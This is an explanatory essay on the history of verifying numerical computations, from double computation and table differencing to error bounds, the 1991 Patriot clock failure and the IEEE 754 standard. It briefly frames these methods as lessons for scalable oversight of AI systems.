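# How numerical computing learned to trust machine results nobody could recheck by hand, and what this offers the oversight of AI

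## How calculations were checked before electronic computers

Numerical computing uses arithmetic to get usable numbers from mathematical problems, such as the position of a star or the flight of a shell. Until the 1940s people did the arithmetic, and the usual reason to trust an important result was that someone else had reworked it and got the same figure. Electronic computers then began to produce results faster than anyone could rework them. Over the following decades mathematicians and engineers found other grounds for trust, such as theorems about how far small errors can grow and proofs that a computer verifies line by line. People who supervise AI systems now have a similar difficulty, because they can't check some of those systems' output without help.

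### Double computation and its failures

For about three centuries, a "computer" was a person whose job was to do arithmetic according to fixed instructions, often in a team. Computers typically produced printed tables of logarithms, sines or star positions. Astronomers and navigators looked values up in these tables instead of calculating them, so one wrong digit could mislead every reader who used it.

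The standard safeguard was double computation, in which two people worked out the same values separately and a supervisor compared their sheets. Gaspard de Prony organised the most ambitious use of this method for the French government in the 1790s. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, skilled calculators used them to compute starting numbers, and sixty to eighty people, most of whom knew little beyond elementary arithmetic, filled in the tables by adding and subtracting.

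In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of calculated results for the Astronomical Society. The historian Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that Babbage, dismayed by the discrepancies, exclaimed, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam". Babbage then designed the Difference Engine, a machine meant to calculate tables by repeated addition and set them in type. Swade accepts that the project started with this episode but doubts that errors remained the main motive. Most of Babbage's papers of 1822 discuss the new mathematics that such a machine might make possible.

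The emphasis on errors owes more to *The Calculating Engine*, an 1834 article in the *Edinburgh Review*. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer, wrote it with Babbage's help, though some catalogues list it under Babbage's name. In forty volumes of tables chosen at random, Lardner counted more than 3,700 errors that the publishers had acknowledged. Swade points out that the article grew out of a lecture tour and doesn't account for how tables improve as users report mistakes. The count is therefore poor evidence of how inaccurate the tables in use were.

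Lardner's individual cases are better evidence, because they show how double computation fails. Six errors in a table of logarithms printed at Gouda in 1628 reappeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London over the next two centuries, and in a set printed in Chinese characters, because the makers had copied one another. Matching errors also occurred without copying. Two human computers, working separately, calculated the position of the star χ Cephei for the Astronomical Society's catalogue and got the same wrong figures, digit for digit. The man who examined the catalogue missed the error. Francis Baily later suspected a mistake, but when he recalculated the position he got the same wrong number. He found the slip by accident when he went over the work a second time. Lardner adds that Prony had seen three or more computers independently get the same wrong result.

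Babbage had already pointed out in an 1822 open letter to the chemist Humphry Davy that people who work independently will make the same errors if they look up values in the same faulty table. Engineers now use the term common-mode failure for a fault that makes supposedly independent copies fail on the same input. Two matching results are good evidence only to the extent that they could have gone wrong in different ways.

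### Checking a table by its differences

The Mathematical Tables Project in New York faced the same problem on a larger scale. The Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that created jobs during the Depression, opened it in 1938. By 1940 it had a staff of 450 and, according to NIST, the US standards agency, was the largest computing organisation in the world. Its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, broke each calculation into worksheets that people with little training could follow, mostly with pencil and paper. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* describes one group that did the calculations and a second that checked for errors.

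According to Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, Blanch soon learned that different people using the same technique tend to make the same mistakes, so even computing every number three times left errors in place. Blanch therefore used differencing, in which the checker subtracts each entry in a table from the next, then does the same to the resulting column, and so on. If the entries are values of a polynomial of degree n at equally spaced points, the nth differences are all equal and the higher ones are all zero. Many other smooth functions behave almost like polynomials over short stretches, so their higher differences shrink towards zero too.

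To see how the method works on a table of squares, suppose a computer copies 16² as 265 instead of 256. In the table below, each first and third difference runs from its own row to the next, and the second and fourth differences are centred on their rows.

| n | Entry for n² | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Fourth difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 25 | | | |
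| 13 | 169 | 27 | 2 | 0 | |
| 14 | 196 | 29 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 225 | 40 | 11 | −27 | −36 |
| 16 | 265 | 24 | −16 | 27 | 54 |
| 17 | 289 | 35 | 11 | −9 | −36 |
| 18 | 324 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 19 | 361 | 39 | 2 | | |
| 20 | 400 | | | | |

Suppose a table of the squares of whole numbers lists 16² as 265 instead of 256. A checker can find and correct the mistake without recalculating any squares, by taking the differences between successive entries, then the differences between those differences, and so on. In a correct table, the second differences are all 2 and the fourth differences are all 0. Here the fourth differences near the mistake are 9, −36, 54, −36, 9, which is 9 times the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1. These are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, and a single wrong entry always produces a multiple of them. The largest value, 54, is level with the wrong entry in the difference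 table. Dividing it by 6 gives the size of the error, 9, and subtracting 9 from 265 restores 256.

Real tables are harder to check, because the entries are rounded and differencing magnifies the rounding as well. Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences—I*, showed that if every entry may be off by half a unit in its last place, rounding alone can produce a pth difference as large as 2^(p − 1) units, so the checker needs a threshold below which to ignore irregularities. Large slips still stand out. Miller's example is a five-decimal table that gives the logarithm of 19 as 1.27857 when it should be 1.27875. In the correct table no fifth difference exceeds 8 units, but near the slip they reach 180 and 182, and the binomial pattern gives the correct adjustment of 18 units. Small slips can go unnoticed, because even eighth differences guarantee the detection of an isolated error only when it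 is about 3.2 units or more in the last place.

Miller also insisted that a satisfactory check should be independent of the original work in both method and figures. Differencing comes close to this ideal, since it uses only subtraction and the smoothness of the function. But it detects errors by finding entries that disagree with their neighbours, so it can miss a systematic error that shifts the neighbours too. A table of n² + 1 printed under the heading "squares" would pass, because its differences are the same as those of n².

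This is presumably why the Project did not rely on differencing alone. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes how the staff calculated the logarithms to twenty places, differenced the results, rounded them to sixteen places and differenced them again. They also checked the two volumes for whole numbers against the two for decimals. The logarithm of 2805, for example, must exceed that of 0.2805 by exactly 4 ln 10, so the staff added entries in groups of ten and confirmed that matching sums differed by 40 ln 10. Because they had derived the decimal volumes from the others by subtracting 4 ln 10, this test could catch a slip in the subtraction or the copying, but not an error in an original logarithm, which would have carried over and left the difference unchanged.

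The third check was the strongest. The staff compared about 80,000 of their values with a separate table of common logarithms, converted to natural logarithms by multiplying by ln 10, and found no error in either table. The two tables had different makers, a safeguard the χ Cephei calculation lacked.

### Electronic machines

ENIAC, which the US Army commissioned during the Second World War to calculate artillery tables, went into service in 1946. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) reports that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the path of a shell in flight for sixty seconds, while ENIAC needed 30 seconds. The hand figure is approximate, and the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours. These figures make ENIAC between 1,400 and 2,400 times as fast, once its operators had set up the problem. A staff of 450 rechecking its trajectories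 full-time with desk calculators could not have kept up.

Some results were out of reach by hand. Wittenberg University's *The Eniac and Pi* recounts that William Shanks calculated π by hand to 607 digits in the nineteenth century but made an error at the 528th. In 1949 ENIAC produced more than 2,000 digits in 70 hours.

ENIAC needed checking at least as much as people did. It had nearly 20,000 vacuum tubes, and the U.S. Army's *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC*, whose test procedure dates from March 1948, put the average run without some failure at only a few hours. The troublesome tubes were the borderline ones, which might misbehave once in a hundred or a thousand operations. The operators relied on repeating calculations and on running problems with known answers, and the Army's test program combined the two. To test the multiplier, they fed in about 120 punched cards, each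 carrying two numbers and their correct product. ENIAC performed each multiplication a hundred times to give an intermittent fault a chance to appear, then compared the total with the known value and printed any difference.

The full set of tests took an hour or more, much of it spent setting and resetting 3,600 switches by hand, and according to the Army's manual this resetting could itself introduce mistakes. The tests also showed only whether the machine was working while they ran, so a tube that passed in the morning could still fail in the afternoon and spoil a trajectory calculation.

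The other obvious substitute for a second person was to repeat the job, as Babbage had planned for in the 1822 letter. On the Difference Engine each number builds on the ones before it, so an error early in a page would carry through to the end, and the operator could compare the last number with a value calculated beforehand. If the two disagreed, rerunning the whole page would be quicker than looking for the cause. A second run on the same machine works well for an intermittent fault, but a permanent one will give the same wrong answer twice.

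### Rounding and the other ways a result can be wrong

Even a machine that works perfectly makes errors, because it keeps only a fixed number of digits. The product of two ten-digit numbers can have twenty digits, so a ten-digit machine has to round it. Von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, were among the first to analyse how this rounding affects a long calculation. They kept every number between −1 and 1 and stored it to a fixed number of digits, so each rounded product was off by at most half a unit in the last place, however small the product was.

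Most scientific computing since then has used floating-point numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, and most real numbers must be rounded to fit. The exponent lets the same format hold very large and very small values, and it makes the rounding error proportional to the size of the result. Write fl(x op y) for what the machine returns when asked for x op y, where op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The usual model of machine arithmetic is then

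fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

Here d is the relative error of that one operation, and u, the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error that rounding one number to the format can cause. The model applies when the result is neither too large nor too small for the exponent. The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic later let programmers rely on the model.

With three decimal digits, u is 0.005. The exact product of 2.34 and 4.56 is 10.6704, which the machine rounds to 10.7, so d is about 0.0028 and within the limit. In double precision, the format most scientific software uses, u is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

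One such error is almost always harmless, but several together may not be. On the same three-digit machine, 1000 + 1 is rounded from 1001 to 1000, a relative error of only 0.001. Subtracting 1000 then gives 0, although the true answer is 1. The result has no correct digits, even though both operations fit the model.

Rounding is also just one way for a machine result to be wrong. von Neumann and Goldstine listed four sources of error: the theory behind the problem, the measured data, the replacement of infinite processes by finite ones, and rounding. They took for granted a sound machine running the right program. Without that assumption, and leaving aside bad input data, which a flawless calculation will faithfully carry through, the list looks like this:

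- Rounding error enters whenever an exact result does not fit the number format.
- Approximation error comes from replacing the mathematics with something finite. For the logarithms of primes above 10,009 the Mathematical Tables Project used one term of an infinite series. The first term it dropped is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, so the shortcut was safe at twenty decimal places, but not every shortcut is.
- A program error makes the machine carry out the wrong steps, as a single missed switch could on ENIAC.
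- A design error in the chip gives every copy of that chip the same wrong answer to the same question.
- A random hardware fault, such as a borderline tube, spoils one result and may never recur.
- A wrong specification is a mistake in the statement of what the program or circuit is supposed to do. The table of n² + 1 is correct for anyone who wanted n² + 1.

Each of the methods that replaced double computation catches only some errors. A bound on rounding error is of little use if the program is wrong, and a second chip of the same design will repeat any error in that design. Even a proof that a circuit meets its specification does not show that the specification was right.

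AI systems now give answers that no person can rework, and often nobody can specify exactly what a right answer would be. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output. One question for the field is which of these methods of checking calculations still give grounds for trust in such cases.

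## How rounding errors are bounded in advance, and what went wrong in the Patriot clock

A single rounding error is tiny, but a long calculation contains millions of them, and each one affects the steps that follow. In 1947, von Neumann and Goldstine estimated that a six-hour job on the electronic computers of the near future would need about ten million multiplications. Nobody could trace that many errors one by one, so mathematicians looked for a bound, a limit on the total error that they could work out before running the calculation.

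They did most of this early work on systems of linear equations, such as 3x + 2y = 7 and x − y = 4, but with dozens of unknowns. These systems are common in science and engineering. They also make it easier to study rounding separately from other kinds of error, because elimination, the method taught in school, would give the exact answer in a finite number of steps if the arithmetic were exact.

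In elimination, the solver subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others to remove the first unknown from them. The solver then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from the equations below it, and so on, until the last equation contains a single unknown. The solver finds its value and works back up through the other equations to find the rest. An error made early enters every later equation, and in the 1940s many mathematicians feared that such errors would grow out of control.

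### Hotelling's warning and two systems solved by hand

In 1943, the American statistician Harold Hotelling published the most influential estimate of how rounding errors grow during elimination. Dopico (2012), in *Alan Turing and the origins of modern Gaussian elimination*, recounts that Hotelling's bound for a system of n equations grew as 4^(n − 1), as if each stage of elimination could multiply the earlier errors by four. To be safe, a computer would need about 0.6 extra decimal digits for every equation. Bueler (2013), in *Review of Turing (1948)*, notes that 1,000 equations would then need 600-digit arithmetic.

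Hotelling advised against relying on elimination for large systems and recommended iterative methods, which start from a guess and improve it step by step. According to Dopico, for about five years mathematicians came close to discarding elimination. Von Neumann was also pessimistic about it until 1947.

Experience with desk calculators did not fit this account. In his 1970 Turing Award lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson describes solving a system of twelve equations during the war at Britain's Armament Research Department. He worked to ten decimals. By the last stage the remaining coefficient was so small that it had only about six significant digits, so he expected at most six correct figures in the answers. When he substituted the answers into the original equations as a check, the two sides of all twelve equations agreed to ten figures.

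Wilkinson couldn't explain this, but he told his superior that he had "the exact solution" to a problem whose right-hand sides differed from the given ones only in the tenth figure.

In 1946 Wilkinson joined the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, where Alan Turing was designing an electronic computer. Some time later the laboratory received a system of 18 equations. After much theorising, Turing, Wilkinson and their colleagues Leslie Fox and Charles Goodwin decided to solve it on desk machines. Turing expected the attempt to fail, and Hotelling's bound gave him reason to, since it allowed an error of 4¹⁷, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁰, units in the last decimal place, enough to destroy all ten decimals.

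The calculation went much as it had for the twelve equations. The last coefficient shrank to about 10⁻⁴, but the answers satisfied the original equations to within about 10⁻¹⁰. The group then calculated a correction to the answers, which convinced them that the first set had been right to almost six figures. Elimination had lost about four digits instead of ten. It was still unclear why answers with only six correct figures satisfied the equations to ten.

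### The analyses of 1947 and 1948

In their 1947 paper von Neumann and Goldstine supplied the first rigorous evidence that elimination was safer than Hotelling's bound suggested. They studied how to invert a matrix, the square grid of coefficients in a system of equations. Once the solver has the inverse, multiplying it by the right-hand sides gives the answers. They concluded that matrices of order 15, 50 and 150 (that is, with that many rows) can usually be inverted with a loss of 8, 10 and 12 digits. Hotelling's rule of 0.6 digits per equation gives very different figures for large systems:

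| Number of equations | Digits lost by Hotelling's rule | Digits lost by von Neumann and Goldstine's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 12 |

The new estimate grows as the fourth power of n, whereas Hotelling's grows exponentially. It is qualified by "usually" because von Neumann and Goldstine had to assume something about which matrices occur in practice. Their detailed analysis of elimination also covered only positive definite matrices, a well-behaved class that arises when scientists fit formulas to data. They first converted other matrices to this class, which can make a problem much more sensitive to error.

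Suppose a sum involves m roundings, each with an error of up to half a unit in the last place. In the worst case, all the errors are that large and have the same sign, for a total of m/2 units. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, the typical total is only about 0.29√m units. For ten million roundings, that is about 900 units instead of five million. Von Neumann and Goldstine saw the appeal of the statistical figure but deliberately used the worst case almost throughout, because it holds whether or not the errors behave randomly. This is one reason proven error bounds are often much larger than the errors people observe.

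In *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes*, Turing (1948) studied rounding errors in elimination for general matrices. He credited Fox's practical work with prompting the research, and concluded that the errors are normally moderate, though Bueler notes that Turing did not fully prove his estimates. Turing also found matrices for which the error can double at nearly every stage. Exponential growth was therefore possible in principle, but he thought a person would have to be very unlucky to encounter it.

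Turing distinguished between two purposes of an error estimate. Someone who already has a result wants to be certain how accurate it is, and may be willing to do extra work to find out. Someone planning a calculation wants to know whether the method is likely to work at all, and needs an estimate in terms of quantities that are familiar beforehand. Turing's paper dealt mainly with the second purpose. It used a measure of how sensitive a system of equations is to small changes, which he named the condition number.

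### Backward error and condition number

Wilkinson's remark to his superior contained the idea that eventually explained the two hand calculations. He described his answers as exactly right for a slightly different problem. The more obvious way to judge a computed answer is by its forward error, the difference between it and the true answer. The backward error is instead the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. In *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, a 2025 article, Urschel asks whether the computed answer is "the right answer to almost the right question".

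For a single addition this is just a way of rewriting the rounding model from the previous section:

fl(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + d) = x(1 + d) + y(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

The machine's sum is the exact sum of two numbers that each differ from the originals by a relative amount of at most u, the unit roundoff. Whether such a small change matters depends on the problem. The condition number is the factor by which a problem can magnify small relative changes in its input. Together the two quantities give a rule that numerical analysts use constantly:

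relative forward error ≤ condition number × relative backward error.

The rule is approximate in general, and reliable when the backward error is small enough.

The previous section described a three-digit machine that calculates 1000 + 1 − 1000 and gets 0 instead of 1. If each of the three inputs changes by a relative amount e, the result can change by as much as 1000e + e + 1000e, or 2001e. The true result is 1, so the condition number is 2,001. Changing each input by one part in 2,001, about 0.0005, is enough to make 0 the exact answer. That is a tenth of the machine's unit roundoff, so the arithmetic was very good by the standard of backward error. The result is still wrong by 100 per cent because the problem is extremely sensitive and multiplies that small relative change by 2,001.

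For a system of equations the easiest evidence about backward error is the residual, which is what is left over when the computed answer is put back into the equations. If the system is Ax = b, with A the matrix of coefficients and b the right-hand sides, and the computed answer is x̂, then the residual is b − Ax̂. Take this system:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The true answer is x = 1, y = 1. Suppose a program returns x = 2, y = 0. The first equation holds exactly, and the left-hand side of the second is 2 instead of 2.0001. The largest residual is only 0.0001, although both unknowns are wrong by 1.

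This happens because the two equations describe nearly parallel lines, and points far from where they cross can lie very close to both. The condition number of A measures this effect. It is the size of A times the size of its inverse, where the size of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The size of A is 2.0001. The rows of the inverse are (10001, −10000) and (−10000, 10000), so its size is 20,001. The condition number is therefore about 40,000.

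The wrong answer (2, 0) would be exactly right if the second right-hand side were 2 instead of 2.0001. This is a relative change of about 0.00005 in the right-hand sides. Multiplying by 40,000 gives 2, so the rule allows a relative error of up to 200 per cent, and the actual error is 100 per cent. If 2.0001 came from an instrument accurate only to 0.0001, no calculation could determine which of the two answers was correct.

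A good program on a modern machine would not return (2, 0). Its backward error would be close to u, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the forward error in this system would be at most around 4 × 10⁻¹², which leaves eleven correct digits.

The same rule explains the hand calculations at Teddington. The residuals of 10⁻¹⁰ showed that the backward error was tiny. The equations were somewhat sensitive, and a condition number of around 10,000 would turn an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the data into one of 10⁻⁶ in the answers, which is consistent with the six correct figures.

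Sensitivity can also come from how someone writes a problem. Turing's example begins with the equations 1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2. He added a hundredth of the first to the second and replaced the first with the result, −0.786x + 1.709y = −1.173. The new pair has the same solution, but its condition number is about 275, while the original pair's is about 2. Rounding that would do no harm in the original pair can therefore remove two digits of accuracy from the solution of the new pair.

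### Wilkinson's bound for elimination

A residual can be computed only once there is an answer to check. To predict that elimination will have a small backward error, someone has to trace the rounding errors through the method itself. In 1947, von Neumann and Goldstine suggested accepting a computed inverse if it was the exact inverse of a nearby matrix. In 1948, Turing noticed that in a variant of elimination, most of the error was equivalent to an error in the original coefficients. Wilkinson developed these ideas into a general analysis in 1961.

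Elimination in effect splits A into two triangular matrices. L records the multiples that the solver subtracted, and U holds the coefficients that remain. In exact arithmetic LU = A. Urschel gives a modern version of Wilkinson's result, in which the computed matrices satisfy

LU = A + H, with |H| ≤ 2(n − 1)u(|A| + |L||U|), ignoring terms of order u².

The bars mean that the inequality applies entry by entry to absolute values. H is the change to the original coefficients that would make the computed L and U exactly right, so it measures backward error. Since u is tiny, H can be large only if L or U has entries much larger than those of A. The size of the backward error therefore depends mainly on how much the numbers grow during elimination.

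Growth depends on the order in which the solver uses the equations. The three-digit machine fails on 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 when it uses them in that order. The true answer is very close to x = 1, y = 1, and the condition number is only about 4. To remove x from the second equation, the solver subtracts 10,000 times the first, which should leave −9999y = −9998. The machine rounds both numbers to −10,000 and gets y = 1. The first equation then gives x = 0 instead of about 1.

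If the solver swaps the two equations first, the multiplier is 0.0001 instead of 10,000, and the machine finds x = 1 and y = 1. Checking the residual would also have exposed the bad answer, because x = 0 and y = 1 make the left side of the second equation 1 instead of 2. This problem was not sensitive to small errors, so the method was at fault, the reverse of the case with the nearly parallel lines.

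The pivot is the coefficient that the solver uses to remove an unknown. Partial pivoting swaps equations so that the pivot is the largest coefficient available in its column. Complete pivoting, which the group at Teddington used, searches all the remaining coefficients for the largest. Partial pivoting is much quicker, but in the worst case the entries grow exponentially. This happens when a matrix has 1s on the diagonal and in the last column, −1s below the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. No swaps take place, and the entries in the last column double at each stage, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 54 equations the last entry reaches 2⁵³, which is large enough for rounding to wipe out every digit in double precision.

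Wilkinson proved a much smaller limit on growth for complete pivoting, but still considered it far too pessimistic. He reported that he had never seen a practical case where the ratio of the first pivot to the last reached 8.

Standard software nevertheless uses partial pivoting, including the built-in solvers in MATLAB, Julia and Python. Urschel explains that it is faster than the alternatives and that numerical analysts have long believed the bad cases to be extremely rare. Trust in the most common method of solving linear equations therefore rests partly on a theorem and partly on decades of experience. Users have some protection even in the rare cases, because the bound refers to the L and U that the machine computed, and a program can check after the run whether their entries have grown.

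Urschel also tested the method on a random system of 1,000 equations whose coefficients were all 0 or 1. Solving it in double precision took a hundredth of a second. An exact solution, using fractions of whole numbers, took almost 40 minutes because the first unknown alone had a numerator and a denominator more than 3,200 binary digits long. The double-precision answer had a relative error of about 4 × 10⁻¹³, which means rounding had lost between three and four digits, whereas Hotelling's rule allowed for a loss of 600.

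All of these bounds assume a correct program and cover only inputs within the range the analyst considered. The 1991 failure of an American air-defence system involved a rounding error that was easy to bound, but the program treated it inconsistently and ran for much longer than its designers had expected.

### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, a radar unit with missile launchers, was defending the nearby air base but did not fire at the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative agency of the US Congress, published its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

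After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where it would be next. The computer then processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as an integer, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary machine can't store 0.1 exactly, because its binary expansion, 0.000110011001100…, never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, *SIAM News*, July 1992) showed that the published errors fit a constant cut off after 23 binary digits. The missing part is 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095, so every converted time was too small by 2⁻²⁰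 of its value, roughly one part in a million.

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second. Multiplying that count by the missing 0.000000095 gives an error of about 0.34 seconds. The relative error was no larger than in the first hour, but it applied to a much larger number because the clock counted from when the operators last started the system.

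Skeel realised that this could not be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar detections, not on the total time since the clock started. If the clock readings at both detections are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For detections one second apart, the error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

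After further inquiries, Skeel reported that the failure came from an incomplete software change. Programmers had written the original software in assembly language about twenty years earlier. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers modified it to deal with fast ballistic missiles and added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. They did not insert the routine in all of the half dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time converted by the old routine from one converted by the new routine, and the errors no longer cancelled.

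The effect is easy to see for two detections that are really one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| Conversion method | First time (s) | Second time (s) | Calculated interval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both | 359,999.656677 | 360,000.656676 | 0.999999 |
| New for both | 360,000.000000 | 360,001.000000 | 1.000000 |
| Old for the first, new for the second | 359,999.656677 | 360,001.000000 | 1.343323 |

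A shared error was dangerous in double computation because it stayed hidden, but it had kept the Patriot program accurate because it cancelled. Correcting only some of the conversions ended that cancellation. An analyst who bounded the error of each conversion separately would have found that the new routine could only improve accuracy. The mistake lay in how the program combined times converted by the old and new routines.

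GAO's report attributes the failure to precision lost in converting the time and doesn't mention the mixture of conversion routines. Its investigators examined the assembly code, whereas Skeel doesn't name his source. But Skeel's version fits the arithmetic better, since a consistent conversion would not have moved the range gate enough to matter.

### Checking GAO's figures

GAO's table of errors for different running times contains a mistake. For 100 hours it gives a calculated time of 359,999.6667 seconds and an inaccuracy of 0.3433 seconds, which should add up to 360,000 but don't. The calculated time should be 359,999.6567. An online transcription of the report introduces another mistake, giving the inaccuracy after eight hours as 0.0025 seconds where the original has 0.0275. The original figure is correct, since 28,800 seconds times 2⁻²⁰ is about 0.0275.

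The table's distances also disagree with the report's text. The table lists a range gate shift of 687 metres after 100 hours, which, divided by the clock error of 0.3433 seconds, gives a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The other rows imply roughly the same speed. But the text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Both distances are consistent with Skeel's statement that a Scud would travel more than half a kilometre in that time.

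The choice of speed does not affect whether the system could track the missile. GAO reports that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to the running time, so it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours and 250 per cent after 100.

Even the inconsistent program would have done little harm under the conditions the Patriot's designers expected. They built the system to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. After four hours the clock error is 0.014 seconds, during which a target at that speed travels about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia the Army kept batteries in fixed positions for days and used them against much faster targets.

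### What the Army knew before the attack

The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift.

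Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still analysed the data, confirmed a loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February in a new version of the software. They did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it failed to track a Scud. GAO later calculated its figure of about 20 hours by simple proportion from the same data.

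On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was on its way. It did not say how long was too long. Officials told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

The new software still had to reach every Patriot site by air and land in wartime. It arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

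The crew at Dhahran might have failed to stop the Scud even with an accurate clock. Skeel notes that critics had seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But the system could at least have tracked the missile if the crew had restarted it in time. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, and GAO concluded that doing so every few hours would have prevented any significant shift. A warning that stated how many hours the system could run between restarts would have been enough for the crew to do this without the new software.

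## How a common arithmetic standard made results predictable

Wilkinson's error bounds assume that every addition, subtraction, multiplication and division has a relative error of at most u. Until the mid-1980s, only some computers met this assumption. William Kahan, a mathematician at Berkeley, recalls in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE 754* (1997) that around 1977 more than a dozen commercially significant kinds of floating-point arithmetic were in use, with different word lengths, precisions and rounding rules. He was the main designer of IEEE 754, the standard that replaced most of them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published it in 1985.

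### Arithmetic before the standard

In double precision, early models of IBM's System/360 mainframe had no guard digit, a spare digit that a machine keeps while it subtracts. Suppose the three-digit decimal machine of the earlier sections has no guard digit either and has to calculate 1.00 − 0.999. It first lines up the decimal points, which forces it to drop the last 9. It then subtracts 0.99 and returns 0.01, which is ten times the true answer. In 1968 IBM added the guard digit and refitted every machine already in the field.

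The VAX, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), set any result to zero if it was closer to zero than the smallest positive number the machine could store. The computed difference between two unequal numbers could therefore be exactly zero. A program that checked that x and y were different before dividing by x − y could still divide by zero.

On Cray supercomputers, the problem was rounding. In exact arithmetic, x/√(x² + y²) can never exceed 1, but Kahan notes that it could on a Cray Y-MP. The Y-MP came out after 1985 but still used Cray's older arithmetic.

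Programmers had to work around quirks in computer arithmetic. Severance, who interviewed Kahan in 1998, mentions a computer that treated some values as non-zero in addition but as zero in division. To make a program reliable, a programmer sometimes had to multiply every value by 1.0 or insert the statement X = (X + X) − X, which leaves X unchanged in ordinary algebra. Hough (2019) adds in *The IEEE Standard 754* that programs meant to run on many machines were often much more complicated than those written for one.

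### What IEEE 754 specifies

The 1985 standard defines two main formats. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits, and double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53.

The standard's central rule is correct rounding. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, the machine must return the representable number that the rounding rule assigns to the exact result. By default this is the nearest one, or in a tie, the one whose last binary digit is 0. Each operation then has only one permitted answer, so any two compliant machines must agree on every bit. Intel's Pentium broke this rule for some divisions in 1994. For functions such as sines and exponentials, the standard recommends correct rounding but does not require it, according to *What Is IEEE Standard Arithmetic* (2020).

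A programmer can also choose a directed rounding mode, which rounds always up, always down or always towards zero. A three-digit machine that calculates 1/3 twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, gets 0.333 and 0.334, and the true value must lie between them. Interval arithmetic, the subject of the next section, is based on such bounds.

Some operations have no sensible finite answer. Dividing 3 by 0 gives infinity, which the standard treats as a value that later steps can use. Dividing 0 by 0, or taking the square root of a negative number, gives NaN, short for "not a number". Any arithmetic operation on a NaN gives another NaN, so an invalid step early in a calculation usually remains visible at the end.

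The machine also sets a flag, a stored bit, when an operation is invalid, divides by zero, overflows, underflows or has to round. The flag stays set until the program clears it, so a program can run a long calculation and check for trouble once at the end. Many programmers couldn't use the flags because most programming languages had no way to refer to them. In Woehr (1997), *A Conversation with William Kahan*, Kahan says that, as he understood it, Microsoft's C compiler cleared the invalid-operation flag after every statement, before the programmer's code could read it.

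### Gradual underflow

Underflow happens when a result is closer to zero than the smallest number in the normal format. Suppose the three-digit machine cannot use an exponent below −9, so its smallest normal number is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹. If x is 1.23 × 10⁻⁹ and y is 1.20 × 10⁻⁹, their difference is 0.03 × 10⁻⁹, which would need an exponent of −11 to be written with a non-zero leading digit. A machine like the VAX would return zero.

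IEEE 754 instead requires subnormal numbers, which keep the smallest exponent and allow leading zeros. The machine can then store 0.03 × 10⁻⁹ in that form. This is called gradual underflow because subnormal numbers lose digits one at a time as they approach zero.

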